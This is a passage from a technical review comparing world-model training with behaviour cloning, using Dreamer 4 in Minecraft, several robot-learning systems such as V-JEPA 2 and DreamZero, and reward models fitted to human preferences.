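Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true code), and the network has to recover $z_{\text{true}}$. It generates a new frame by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in four passes, which is fast enough to produce 21 frames a second on one processor. People who attempted 16 building, fighting and crafting tasks inside the model completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, the context of Dreamer 4's model covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

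In the second phase, the network also learns to output actions and rewards. The recordings include a log of events, such as mining a block or making a tool, and the team turned these into rewards for 20 tasks. Given the task and the frames so far, summarised as $h_t$, the network learns to predict the next few actions and rewards by minimising

$$-\sum_{n} \ln p(a_{t+n} \mid h_t) \;-\; \sum_{n} \ln p(r_{t+n} \mid h_t)$$

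The first sum is behaviour cloning and the second trains a reward model. Cloning uses only clips in which the player completes one of the tasks. Frame prediction continues alongside cloning, but on ordinary clips, because a world model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

The third phase is imagination training. Each imagined run starts from a recorded moment, and the reward model scores it. A value estimate predicts how much reward should follow each moment. Training then sorts the imagined moments into a set $D^+$ that turned out at least as well as predicted and a set $D^-$ that turned out worse, and minimises

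$$\frac{0.5}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\frac{0.5}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;0.3\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{clone}})$$

This makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The last term is a penalty, averaged over the imagined moments, for straying from the cloned policy. The penalty should also limit model exploitation, since actions that no player would take are probably absent from the world model's training data.

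In the final test, a fixed list of 25 steps, from ten logs to diamonds, guided the agent. People wrote the list, so Dreamer 4 didn't have to discover the order in which to make things.

### Prediction and imagination as separate gains

Hafner and colleagues compared several agents over 1,000 one-hour games each, in randomly generated worlds.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
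| VPT, cloned from web video and then from early play | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloned from contractor play, no task instructions | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloned from contractor play, with task instructions | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (a pretrained image-and-text model), then cloning | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| World model, then cloning | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| World model, cloning and imagination training (Dreamer 4) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

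Starting from the world model raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagination training raised it further to 29.0%. Pretraining on prediction therefore accounted for more than half of the total gain, even though the agent at that stage only cloned actions and never used its predictions to choose them.

Prediction may explain less of the first gain than it appears to. Gemma 3 reached 11.2% without any pretraining on Minecraft video prediction, so much of the benefit could come from starting with almost any capable network. Besides having a different training target, the world model also had more footage to learn from. It trained on all the recordings, while the policy cloned from scratch trained only on clips in which players completed tasks.

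Imagination training made little difference to how often the agent obtained easy items, but it made the agent faster. In successful games, Dreamer 4 took 13.3 minutes to make an iron pickaxe, compared with 17.0 before imagination training. The benefit was clearest for diamonds, which no other agent in the comparison found. Dreamer 4 found them in only seven of 1,000 games (0.7%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%.

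VPT with reinforcement learning found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4 and in shorter games, but it needed about 230,000 hours of practice in the real game, while Dreamer 4 needed none. The comparison is meant for settings like robotics, where practice is slow or dangerous and that many hours would take one robot about 26 years.

### What "100 times less data" counts

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 beats VPT's offline agent with 100 times less data. They count all 270,000 hours of web video that VPT's team found, but VPT's policy trained on only about 70,000 of them, so the difference is closer to 28 times.

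The two kinds of hours also differ greatly in price. Dreamer 4 used far less video than VPT, but all of it was the expensive kind, recorded from paid players whose commands the software logged. At $20 an hour, its 2,541 hours would cost about $51,000, compared with about $39,000 for the 1,962 hours used to produce VPT's labels.

The world model doesn't explain the whole difference either. The policy cloned from contractor play without task instructions is the closest match to VPT, which also receives no instructions. This newer policy used no world model, no web video and a small fraction of VPT's data, yet it made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of games, while VPT never made one.

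This casts some doubt on VPT's central argument, that contractor play is much more useful for training an inverse dynamics model than for training a policy. In tests by Baker and colleagues, small policies cloned directly from up to 1,000 hours of contractor play didn't make crafting tables. Policies did so only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video. The newer clone made one in 63.8% of games, but it trained on selected clips and learned to predict several actions ahead. Dreamer 4's system also uses much sharper images than VPT's (640 by 360 pixels instead of 128 by 128). A fair comparison would train the newer kind of network on VPT's machine-labelled video as well.

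### How far 100 labelled hours go

The best evidence that world models can reduce the need for action labels comes from a separate experiment with Dreamer 4. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but hid most of the actions. They then gave it 320 frames from new recordings and the real actions that followed, had it predict the next 16 frames, and compared its predictions with the actual frames.

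They used two standard measures of image similarity. PSNR rises as the average pixel error falls, and SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Each result is the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved with $n$ hours of actions:

$$\frac{\text{score}(n)-\text{score}(0)}{\text{score}(2541)-\text{score}(0)}$$

| Hours with actions | Cost at $20 an hour | PSNR | SSIM |
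|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | $50,820 | 100% | 100% |

The model therefore got most of the benefit of action labels from 4% of them. The labelled hours were the first in the dataset and covered fewer players and worlds than a random selection would have, so the test was somewhat harder than necessary.

The team also tested whether what the model learned about the effects of actions carried over to unfamiliar places. Most of Minecraft takes place in the Overworld, but the game also includes the Nether, full of lava and red rock, and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. The team trained the model with action labels from the Overworld only, plus unlabelled video from the other two regions. In those two regions, the model achieved 76% of the possible improvement in PSNR and 80% in SSIM. The unlabelled video was essential, as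 a model trained without any video of the Nether in an earlier trial predicted it poorly.

A developer would need this kind of transfer to learn from web video, but the test was fairly easy. The controls are the same in all three regions. Some rules change (in the Nether, a bed explodes if a player tries to sleep in it), but an average over pixels is a poor measure of whether the model has learned such exceptions. The unlabelled video also came from the same contractors and recording software as the labelled video, so it had none of the logos, cuts and odd settings found in web video.

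More importantly, these experiments measured prediction, not success at tasks. Sixteen frames last 0.8 seconds, while getting a diamond takes 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues didn't report how well an agent built on the 100-hour model would play. Such an agent would have only 100 hours of actions to clone from in the second phase, and it would still need the event log to learn its rewards. In the simulator studies, several world models predicted well but planned badly, so a good prediction score here doesn't guarantee that an agent would play well.

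Results in VPT's equivalent test also levelled off at about 100 hours, and that test did measure how the resulting policies played. The available evidence suggests that a developer with $2,000 for labels and plenty of clean video could choose either route.

### Newer ways to use unlabelled play

Several later projects tried to use even fewer human labels. *D2E* (2025) extended VPT's method beyond Minecraft with one inverse dynamics model for many games. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) reports that D2E trained on 259 hours of human demonstrations and about 1,000 hours of machine-labelled play. It also reports that third-person games are difficult to label because the inverse dynamics model must separate the camera's movement from the character's.

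In *NitroGen*, a team led by NVIDIA (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy of the same name using action labels that were already visible in the video. Some players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The team collected 71,000 hours of such footage and trained a network on automatically generated images to read the controller. The network identified buttons with 96% accuracy. The team then kept the 40,000 hours with the most activity, covering more than 1,000 games, and trained the policy to imitate the players' actions. They masked the picture of the controller so that the policy could not learn to copy the answer from the screen.

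The 40,000 hours of video from other games cost almost nothing to label, but they replaced little of the training data needed for a new game. After fine-tuning on a game it hadn't seen, the policy completed on average 10% more tasks, in relative terms, than a network trained from scratch on the same data. The largest gain was 52%, on one type of task with 30 hours of data.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mirror that combines two models. A video planner generates the frames that an expert player would see next, and an inverse dynamics model infers the actions from those frames. The planner needs no action labels, and the inverse dynamics model needs no information about the task.

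Mirror can train its inverse dynamics model without any human labels. The agent tries to follow the planner's video by guessing an action, then observes what happens. The action and its result become a training example, even if the attempt failed. Random variation in the actions is important because the agent may guess wrong repeatedly when it first has to mine a block. The planner keeps generating the same next frame until a random action works. The model learns from that success, and the agent can get further next time.

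Ryu and colleagues trained the planner on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video from VPT's collection, without the actions, and then fine-tuned it. After five hours of practice, Mirror beat every rival that didn't use hand-written rules on a set of tasks with goals that are hard to score, such as making a beautiful waterfall. It also made an iron pickaxe without rewards or expert action labels, which they say no earlier agent had done through self-improvement alone. When they trained it offline with action labels instead, it found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4, which implies a rate of roughly 5%.

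Mirror's planner has 14 billion parameters and started from NVIDIA's Cosmos3, a pretrained video model. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters and started from scratch, so the eightfold difference may be due to model size and pretraining as much as to the method.

Mirror also depends on expert video in a way that Dreamer 4's world model doesn't, because its planner is in effect a clone of expert players that outputs pictures instead of key presses. The planner may not produce a good plan for a task that nobody has filmed, while an agent with a world model and a reward could at least search for one. Mirror's version without labels also has to practise in the real environment, which is much harder on a robot than in Minecraft.

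### Why the two losses can't be compared

During training, developers track the *loss*, which measures how badly a network predicts its target. If the loss on actions and the loss on future frames were comparable, developers could choose a training target without running agents. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) studied both losses on the same data in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*. The data contained images and controller actions from 8.6 years (about 75,000 hours) of recorded human play in the combat game *Bleeding Edge*.

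They trained transformers of various sizes either to predict the next image or to predict the player's next action. For a given amount of computing $C$, they estimated which network size $N$ and amount of data $D$ gave the lowest loss. Both followed power laws:

$$N \propto C^{a}, \qquad D \propto C^{b}$$

| Target and image format | $a$ | $b$ | With 10 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World modelling, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.51 | Network 3.1×, data 3.2× |
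| World modelling, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.37 | Network 4.2×, data 2.3× |
| Cloning, 540 tokens per image | 0.32 | 0.68 | Network 2.1×, data 4.8× |
| Cloning, one code per image | 0.66 | 0.34 | Network 4.6×, data 2.2× |

With 540 tokens per image, the best amount of data grows much faster for cloning than for world modelling, but the difference disappears when the cloned policy receives each image as a single code. The image format matters at least as much as the target, so these laws don't show that either target inherently needs more data. The exponents are also uncertain, since a second fitting method gives $a = 0.47$ instead of 0.66 for the last row. The team had to rely on the second method for the cloning result with 540 tokens.

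Pearce and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two middle rows to how much the network has to predict. Each moment consists of 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens, so a world model gets feedback on 97% of the tokens and a cloned policy on 3%. Actions are also coarser targets, because moving straight ahead gets the same label whether the player is chasing an enemy, escaping from one or heading for a checkpoint. To test this explanation, they trained small networks to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. When the networks got feedback on only one character in 16, and only had to predict which of two groups it belonged to, $a$ fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

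The same differences make the two losses incomparable. Both are the average surprise per predicted token, but a uniform guess among 4,096 possible image tokens has a loss of 12 bits, while a uniform guess about whether a player pressed a button has a loss of one bit. A cloned policy can therefore have a much lower loss than a world model even if it has learned much less about the game. The losses of two world models are also hard to compare if the models divide images into different numbers of tokens.

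Loss can be a good guide to performance when comparing models trained on the same target. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed earlier results for policies cloned in Atari games and NetHack, where networks never saw the same example twice, and found correlations between loss and game score stronger than −0.94. For world models, they found a correlation of about 0.8 between loss and the quality of generated video, but they didn't test how well an agent could act using those models.

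Loss predicts performance less reliably when networks train repeatedly on the same data or move to different footage. The smallest of three VPT policies had the highest loss on web video but played best, until fine-tuning on contractor play reversed the order. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a simulated chess-playing robot, in which the policy with the lowest validation loss never succeeded.

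## Trials on real robots

Every attempt on a real robot takes time, a machine, and a person to reset the scene, so the amount of data a method needs matters more than it does in games or simulators. In the trials published so far, robots that plan with a world model or learn to predict video have usually beaten cloned policies trained on the same demonstrations, especially when demonstrations were scarce or the surroundings were new. But each method's developers ran these trials, often with only ten or twenty attempts per task, and none included an equal comparison with the largest cloned policies.

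### Planning in two unfamiliar laboratories

A team at Meta built the clearest real-world example of the indirect route. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. Training hides patches of a clip, and the network predicts the codes of the hidden patches from the visible ones:

$$\min \; \lVert P(E(x)) - \bar E(y) \rVert_1$$

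$x$ is the visible part of the clip, $y$ is the whole clip, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. $\bar E$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which helps stop the encoder from giving everything the same code. Because the network predicts codes instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

The team then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next code from the current one and the robot's action. The training used less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public collection made with a seven-jointed table-top arm called the Franka. The team calls the recordings "unlabeled" because it ignored any information on tasks, rewards or success. But people steered the arm, and the team calculated the actions from the gripper's position, which DROID records in every frame. In the terms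 of the warehouse example, the recordings are logs with actions. At $118 an hour, 62 hours of teleoperation would cost about $7,300.

To carry out a task, the robot plans as PLDM did in the mazes, by searching for an action whose predicted code is close to the code of a goal picture. The team tested this in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, without collecting any training data there, and compared it with Octo and Cosmos. Octo is a cloned policy from 2024 that was trained on over a million robot trajectories and then on all of DROID. Cosmos is a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, which the team fine-tuned on DROID and used for planning in the same way.

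| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% | Not compared | 60% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% | Not compared | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
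| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Each laboratory ran ten trials per task. Octo had trained on more robot data than V-JEPA 2-AC, so a shortage of data doesn't explain Octo's lower scores. However, a newer policy trained by behavior cloning might have done better.

Cosmos and V-JEPA 2-AC are both world models, but Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. A pick-and-place attempt lasts up to 18 actions, so it can take over an hour with Cosmos and up to about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. V-JEPA 2-AC also compared ten times as many candidate actions in each round of its search, which may partly explain why it performed better.

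People had to help with the longer tasks. For pick-and-place, the experimenters supplied three pictures, showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the finished result. The planner switched from one to the next after a fixed number of moves. Someone has to make these pictures for every new task, which amounts to giving a three-frame demonstration. The pictures may also help explain why V-JEPA 2-AC placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25% when tested on grasping alone. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the camera image which way the arm will move.

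### Adding a world model to the same demonstrations

A cleaner test is to keep the demonstrations fixed and add a world model. Wang, Verghese and Schneider ran one in *Latent Policy Steering with Embodiment-Agnostic Pretrained World Models* (2025), using a Franka arm on three tasks: putting a toy radish in a pot, stacking cups, and putting the pot in an oven.

The researchers first trained a world model on recordings of other robots, or of a person playing with the objects. These recordings lack the Franka's commands, so they used *optical flow* instead, a description of how each part of the picture moves between frames. A hand and a gripper reaching for the same cup produce similar flow. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the Franka's own demonstrations and commands.

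During a task, a cloned policy proposes many short plans, the world model predicts where each one leads, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest value. The researchers trained the value estimate without asking anyone for more labels. They gave a reward $r$ of 1 to the last three steps of each demonstration and 0 to the others, then penalised the policy for drifting away from the demonstrator:

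$$r' = r + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(s, s') - 1\big)$$

Here $s$ is the code the model predicts after the demonstrator's actions, and $s'$ is the code it predicts after the policy's actions. The penalty is zero if the codes point in the same direction and grows to 1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Method | Successes with 30 demonstrations per task | Successes with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 26 of 60 (43%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
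| Cloning plus a model of the same demonstrations | 35 of 60 (58%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| The same, with the model pretrained on 2,000 recordings of other robots | 39 of 60 (65%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| The same, with the model pretrained on an hour of human play | 41 of 60 (68%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

With human play, the success rate rose by a relative 58% with 30 demonstrations and 26% with 50. However, a model trained only on the same 30 demonstrations produced more than half of the 58% gain. The play recordings added six successes in 60 trials, which could easily be chance.

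The hour of play also didn't save much money. With it, 30 demonstrations per task worked about as well as 50 with plain cloning, so it replaced 60 demonstrations across the three tasks. At 48 seconds each, those would take 48 minutes to record and cost about $94. The saving would grow if the same recording helped with many more tasks, but the researchers filmed the play at the same desk where they tested the robot. Their method also needs a fixed camera, because optical flow can't easily separate a moving hand from a moving head. This rules out most of the cheap video filmed with head-mounted cameras.

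The gains were smaller in simulation, where the team could run many more trials. With 30 demonstrations, cloning succeeded 36.6% of the time and the full method 40.0%. With 50 demonstrations, adding a model without pretraining lowered the average success rate from 67.8% to 60.0%, mainly because the demonstrations of one task were too short to train the model well. A pretrained model raised the average to 73.9%. Wang and colleagues expected pretraining to help more in the real world because real scenes are more complicated.

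Fifty demonstrations are still few, and cloning might catch up with more. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, tested this on 12 manipulation tasks, though all of them were simulated. Their system, SAILOR, also starts from a cloned policy and adds a world model. It learns a reward model $R$ from the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts by minimising

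$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[R(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R(z)]$$

This gives high scores to situations $z$ that are typical of the expert and low scores to those typical of the robot. The robot then searches for small corrections to the cloned plan that would bring it back to expert-like situations. The cloned policy is periodically trained on the corrected actions. This resembles DAgger, with a planner in place of the human expert.

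SAILOR beat cloning on every task. On the tasks where the researchers gave cloning more data, it stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations and still trailed SAILOR with 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR used. The reward model also remained reliable when the planner considered eight times as many candidates as in training, which gave it more chances to exploit model errors.

The extra success required practice instead of more demonstrations. Practice takes little effort in a simulator but much more on a real robot. World models also reduce the amount of practice needed, since a model-free method with five times as much practice still did worse than SAILOR. Fangqi Zhu and colleagues went further in *WMPO* (2025) and used imagination training to improve a vision-language-action model. A learned video model generated the attempts, and a second learned model classified each one as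 a success or failure. They first fine-tuned the video model on the policy's own attempts, because a model trained only on expert demonstrations has few examples of failure and predicts failures poorly.

### Policies that predict video and actions together

Many recent systems use prediction without planning. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) explains that a world-action model predicts future observations as well as actions, while a vision-language-action model mainly predicts actions. Pretraining on still images and text helps a vision-language-action model recognise a shoe and understand the word "untie". Pretraining on video can also teach a world-action model how a lace slides when somebody pulls it.

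DreamZero is a large example, with 14 billion parameters. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) built it by training a pretrained video generator on about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels. The network receives noisy versions of the next 1.6 seconds of video and commands, and learns to remove the noise from both together. When it controls the robot, real camera frames replace the predicted ones after each chunk of actions, so errors in the video don't build up.

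It predicts what a competent operator's video would look like and produces commands to match, rather than comparing alternative actions as V-JEPA 2-AC does. It is therefore still a form of behaviour cloning, with an additional training target. In most of its failures, the predicted video was wrong and the robot followed it closely.

NVIDIA compared DreamZero with two vision-language-action models, its own GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$. One version of each started from an image-and-text model and trained on the same robot data as DreamZero. Another trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots before training on the same data. The scores below measure *task progress*, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

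| AgiBot test, 80 attempts per method | DreamZero | Best rival with extra robot data | Rivals with the same robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near 0% |
| New tasks, such as ironing | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |

All the tests took place in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. The 500 hours of teleoperation would cost about $59,000 at $118 an hour, so using them better is worth a lot. DreamZero also led on new tasks with a Franka arm, finishing nine of 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with five of 40 (12.5%) for GR00T and three of 40 (7.5%) for $\pi_{0.5}$.

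The near-zero scores are hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues deliberately collected varied recordings, and they argue that a policy can't learn from such data unless it also predicts the future. They tested cloned policies of up to 14 billion parameters and again found no progress, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. DreamZero did better with varied data (50%) than with an equal amount of repetitive data (33%). But this experiment didn't include a cloned policy trained on repetitive data, the kind developers usually collect for such policies. It therefore doesn't show whether DreamZero would still do better if each method had the data that suits it.

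The advantage shrank with more training on a particular task. After 12 to 40 more hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks, DreamZero was clearly better than the best vision-language-action model at packing fruit, but about level with it at folding shirts and clearing tables. The simulator studies found a similar pattern.

DreamZero can also learn from video without action labels. The team filmed 12 minutes of people doing nine of the new tasks, then continued training on a mixture of this video and the original data. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the gain of 16 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 13. The videos showed the exact tasks in the test, which general web video usually wouldn't.

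In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) freeze a pretrained video model and train a small decoder that turns the model's internal activity into commands. When they gave the decoder information from the real future video instead of a prediction, it succeeded almost every time. This suggests that the hard part is predicting what should happen next, and that turning the prediction into commands takes relatively little data.

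Their main claim is a tenfold saving in demonstrations, which they measured in LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks. With a tenth of the action data, their decoder matched the best result of one built on an image-and-text model. With one demonstration per task, or 2% of the data, it succeeded 77% of the time. With all the data, it succeeded 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% for its closest rival. A policy fine-tuned from a larger robot model did better, at 96.9%.

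On a real two-armed robot, mimic-video scored 72.0% at packing and 93.0% at handing over a package. A cloned policy trained for each task scored 42.6% and 74.1%, even though it had extra cameras on the wrists. The decoder needed only about two hours of recordings per task, but the team had first fine-tuned the video model on 200 hours of recordings from its robots. These trials therefore don't show a tenfold saving in robot recordings.

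Mimic-video often works best without finishing its video prediction. In one set of simulated tests, average success was highest when the video model processed pure noise once and passed its internal activity to the decoder. Pai and colleagues suggest that errors in a finished video cause the decoder to make mistakes. Like Dreamer 4's policy, mimic-video's apparently benefits from what the network learned by predicting video, even without a complete prediction.

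*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, fine-tunes a video model to output an action, a picture of the result and an estimate of future reward. Without planning, it averaged 93.6% on difficult tasks with two real arms, ahead of vision-language-action models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. It can also plan by proposing several actions, predicting their results and choosing the best. As with WMPO, demonstrations alone didn't prepare the model for this because they rarely include failures, so the team trained it further on recordings of the robot's own attempts, including failures. Planning then raised completion by an average of 12.5% on two hard tasks.

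### Actions inferred from video

DreamZero learned from human video by predicting it, without any substitute for the missing action labels. Latent actions can serve as that substitute, making it possible to use such video to train a world model that responds to actions. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a world model on 44,711 hours of video, filmed mostly by crowdsourced workers from their own point of view.

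A latent-action model has two halves. The encoder sees two consecutive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and writes a short code $c_t$. The decoder sees only the first frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the second. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, c_t)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(c_t)\big)$$

The first term rewards a good reconstruction. The second limits how much information the code can carry, and $\beta$ sets how strict the limit is. Since the decoder already has the first frame, which shows the kitchen, the code only needs to describe what changed. In this kind of video, that is mostly the movement of the person's hands and body.

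DreamDojo then learns to predict video from past frames and these codes. To adapt it to a particular robot, Gao and colleagues replace the layer that reads the codes and train the model on recordings that include the robot's real commands. They also tried pretraining without the codes. This taught the model something about how objects behave, but it responded less well to a robot's actions afterwards.

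However, a code inferred from video can reflect an action's result rather than the action itself. When the warehouse robot tries to go east from wet square 45 and its wheels spin, the video shows it staying put. The encoder will probably give this the same code as a command to wait. The world model would then learn that "east" always works, because no failed attempt would have the code for "east". It can learn the real risk of slipping only from recordings that include the commands. The same applies to a hand that squeezes too weakly and drops a cup, so a robot may still need many recordings of delicate tasks labelled with commands.

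Even so, the potential saving is large. DreamDojo's 43,827 hours of crowdsourced video would cost about $90,000 to $130,000 at the price of raw footage, and $3.1 million to $4.4 million at Chen's price for usable footage. The same number of hours of teleoperation would cost $5.2 million. The team reports that the model kept improving on all its benchmarks as they added more video and more varied video. DreamDojo is a simulator, though, so a developer still needs a policy or a planner, and a way to score results.

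### The strongest case for cloning

The cloned policies in these comparisons mostly trained on less data than their developers would use for a product. The best argument for training a policy directly is that it keeps improving with more demonstrations, which are getting cheaper, and that the finished policy is fast and simple, with no need for goal pictures or search. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language-action models can choose actions more than 20 times a second on consumer hardware, whereas DreamZero chooses them seven times a second on two of NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre processors.

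In 2025, Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested $\pi_{0.5}$ by having mobile robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. About 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and the rest came from other robots and the web. The policy improved as the company added more training homes, and with about 100 it did roughly as well as a policy that had also trained in the test homes. This suggests that cloning can work in new surroundings if the demonstrations come from enough different places. However, Wang and colleagues note that an earlier version, $\pi_0$, needed another five to ten hours of data to succeed reliably at a new task.

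Generalist AI has tested much larger amounts of data. It trained its GEN-0 policies on about 270,000 hours of manipulation and reported in 2025 that their error in predicting the next action on new tasks followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data $D$:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. Under a power law, error keeps falling as data grows, but each halving takes more data than the last. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, for example, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. The law describes prediction error, which isn't always a reliable guide to how often a robot succeeds.

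Generalist collected most of its data with wearable devices, so its results also weaken the usual cost argument for world models, which assumes that cloning needs expensive teleoperation.

Cloned policies also gain from human video. Simar Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence reported in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that adding human video nearly doubled performance in situations that only the video covered. They treated people's hand movements as robot actions. The benefit appeared only after the policy had trained on enough different robots, tasks and places, so human video supplemented robot data but didn't replace it. Unlike this method, prediction can also use video in which software can't track the hands, though nobody has shown how much that helps at this scale.

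### How many trials a comparison needs

None of these comparisons is independent. Meta tested V-JEPA 2, NVIDIA tested DreamZero, and NVIDIA and Stanford tested Cosmos Policy together. The robotics company mimic tested mimic-video with academic partners. University researchers both developed and tested Latent Policy Steering and SAILOR. The scaling results for large cloned policies come from companies that sell or plan to sell robot software. Developers usually know how to get the best from their own method and may spend less time tuning a competitor's.

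Small numbers of trials are less of a problem when the difference is large. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup 16 times out of 20, so its true success rate under those conditions is probably between 58% and 92%. Octo succeeded three times out of 20, which gives a range of 5% to 36%. Smaller differences need far more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

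$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

attempts. To distinguish 70% from 60%, that is about 350 each. At five minutes per attempt, testing two methods would take 58 hours of robot time, much less than the 500 hours that DreamZero's team spent on collecting data. More attempts wouldn't show how much a method's results vary between training runs, however. Wang and colleagues trained their models with a single random seed, so a second run might have changed the order of the closest methods.

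Outside tests are becoming easier. Ye and colleagues released DreamZero's weights and the code to run it on RoboArena, a public benchmark in which evaluators at several institutions compare pairs of policies on their own robots without knowing which is which. Blind testing removes one source of bias, but the policies are still trained on different data, so a win on RoboArena wouldn't show which training target made better use of its data.

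## Learning what people want compared with training on feedback directly

In most of the robot trials, a goal picture or a set of demonstrations told the robot what to achieve. Many goals can't be given that way. No one can specify a good summary with a picture or a polite refusal with a formula, so people have to convey such goals by judging what the agent does. A developer can train a policy on those judgements directly, or first fit a reward model to them and then train the policy to score well. In recent experiments using the same judgements, training with a reward model has usually produced better policies, although researchers disagree about why. But developers can't infer what people want from their choices without assuming something about how people make mistakes, and optimising a policy too hard against a reward model makes the policy worse.

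### Scores for behaviour nobody has judged

Developers usually fit reward models to people's comparisons of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same request $x$. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952, converts the difference between their scores $r$ into the probability that a person prefers $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

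Suppose 75% of the warehouse staff prefer a quiet trip to a noisy one past the office. The formula gives 75% when the scores differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Suppose also that 90% prefer the noisy trip to one that ends with the robot blocking the fire exit, so those scores differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The differences add up to 3.3, so the model predicts that 96% would prefer the quiet trip to the blocked exit, although nobody compared those two. A neural network can also score new trips that resemble the ones people judged.

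A reward model saves labels by scoring behaviour that people haven't judged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) established the modern form of this method. People compared clips a second or two long from simulated robots and Atari games. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and a reward model scored the rest. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour and carried at most one bit each.

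Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the general argument in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A manager can see that a parcel arrived undamaged without knowing how to steer the robot. Reinforcement learning then has to work out which moves deserve the credit, which a person giving feedback on single moves would have to do themselves. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is about as hard as giving one unless the agent also has to explain its answer.

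In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters either to imitate good answers or to tell better answers from worse ones, then measured how accurately each model picked the better answer. Training models to tell answers apart worked much better than imitation when the answers could be ranked, as summaries can, but little better when answers were simply right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests.

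### Skipping the reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they usually train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage of training. The second term penalizes moving away from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

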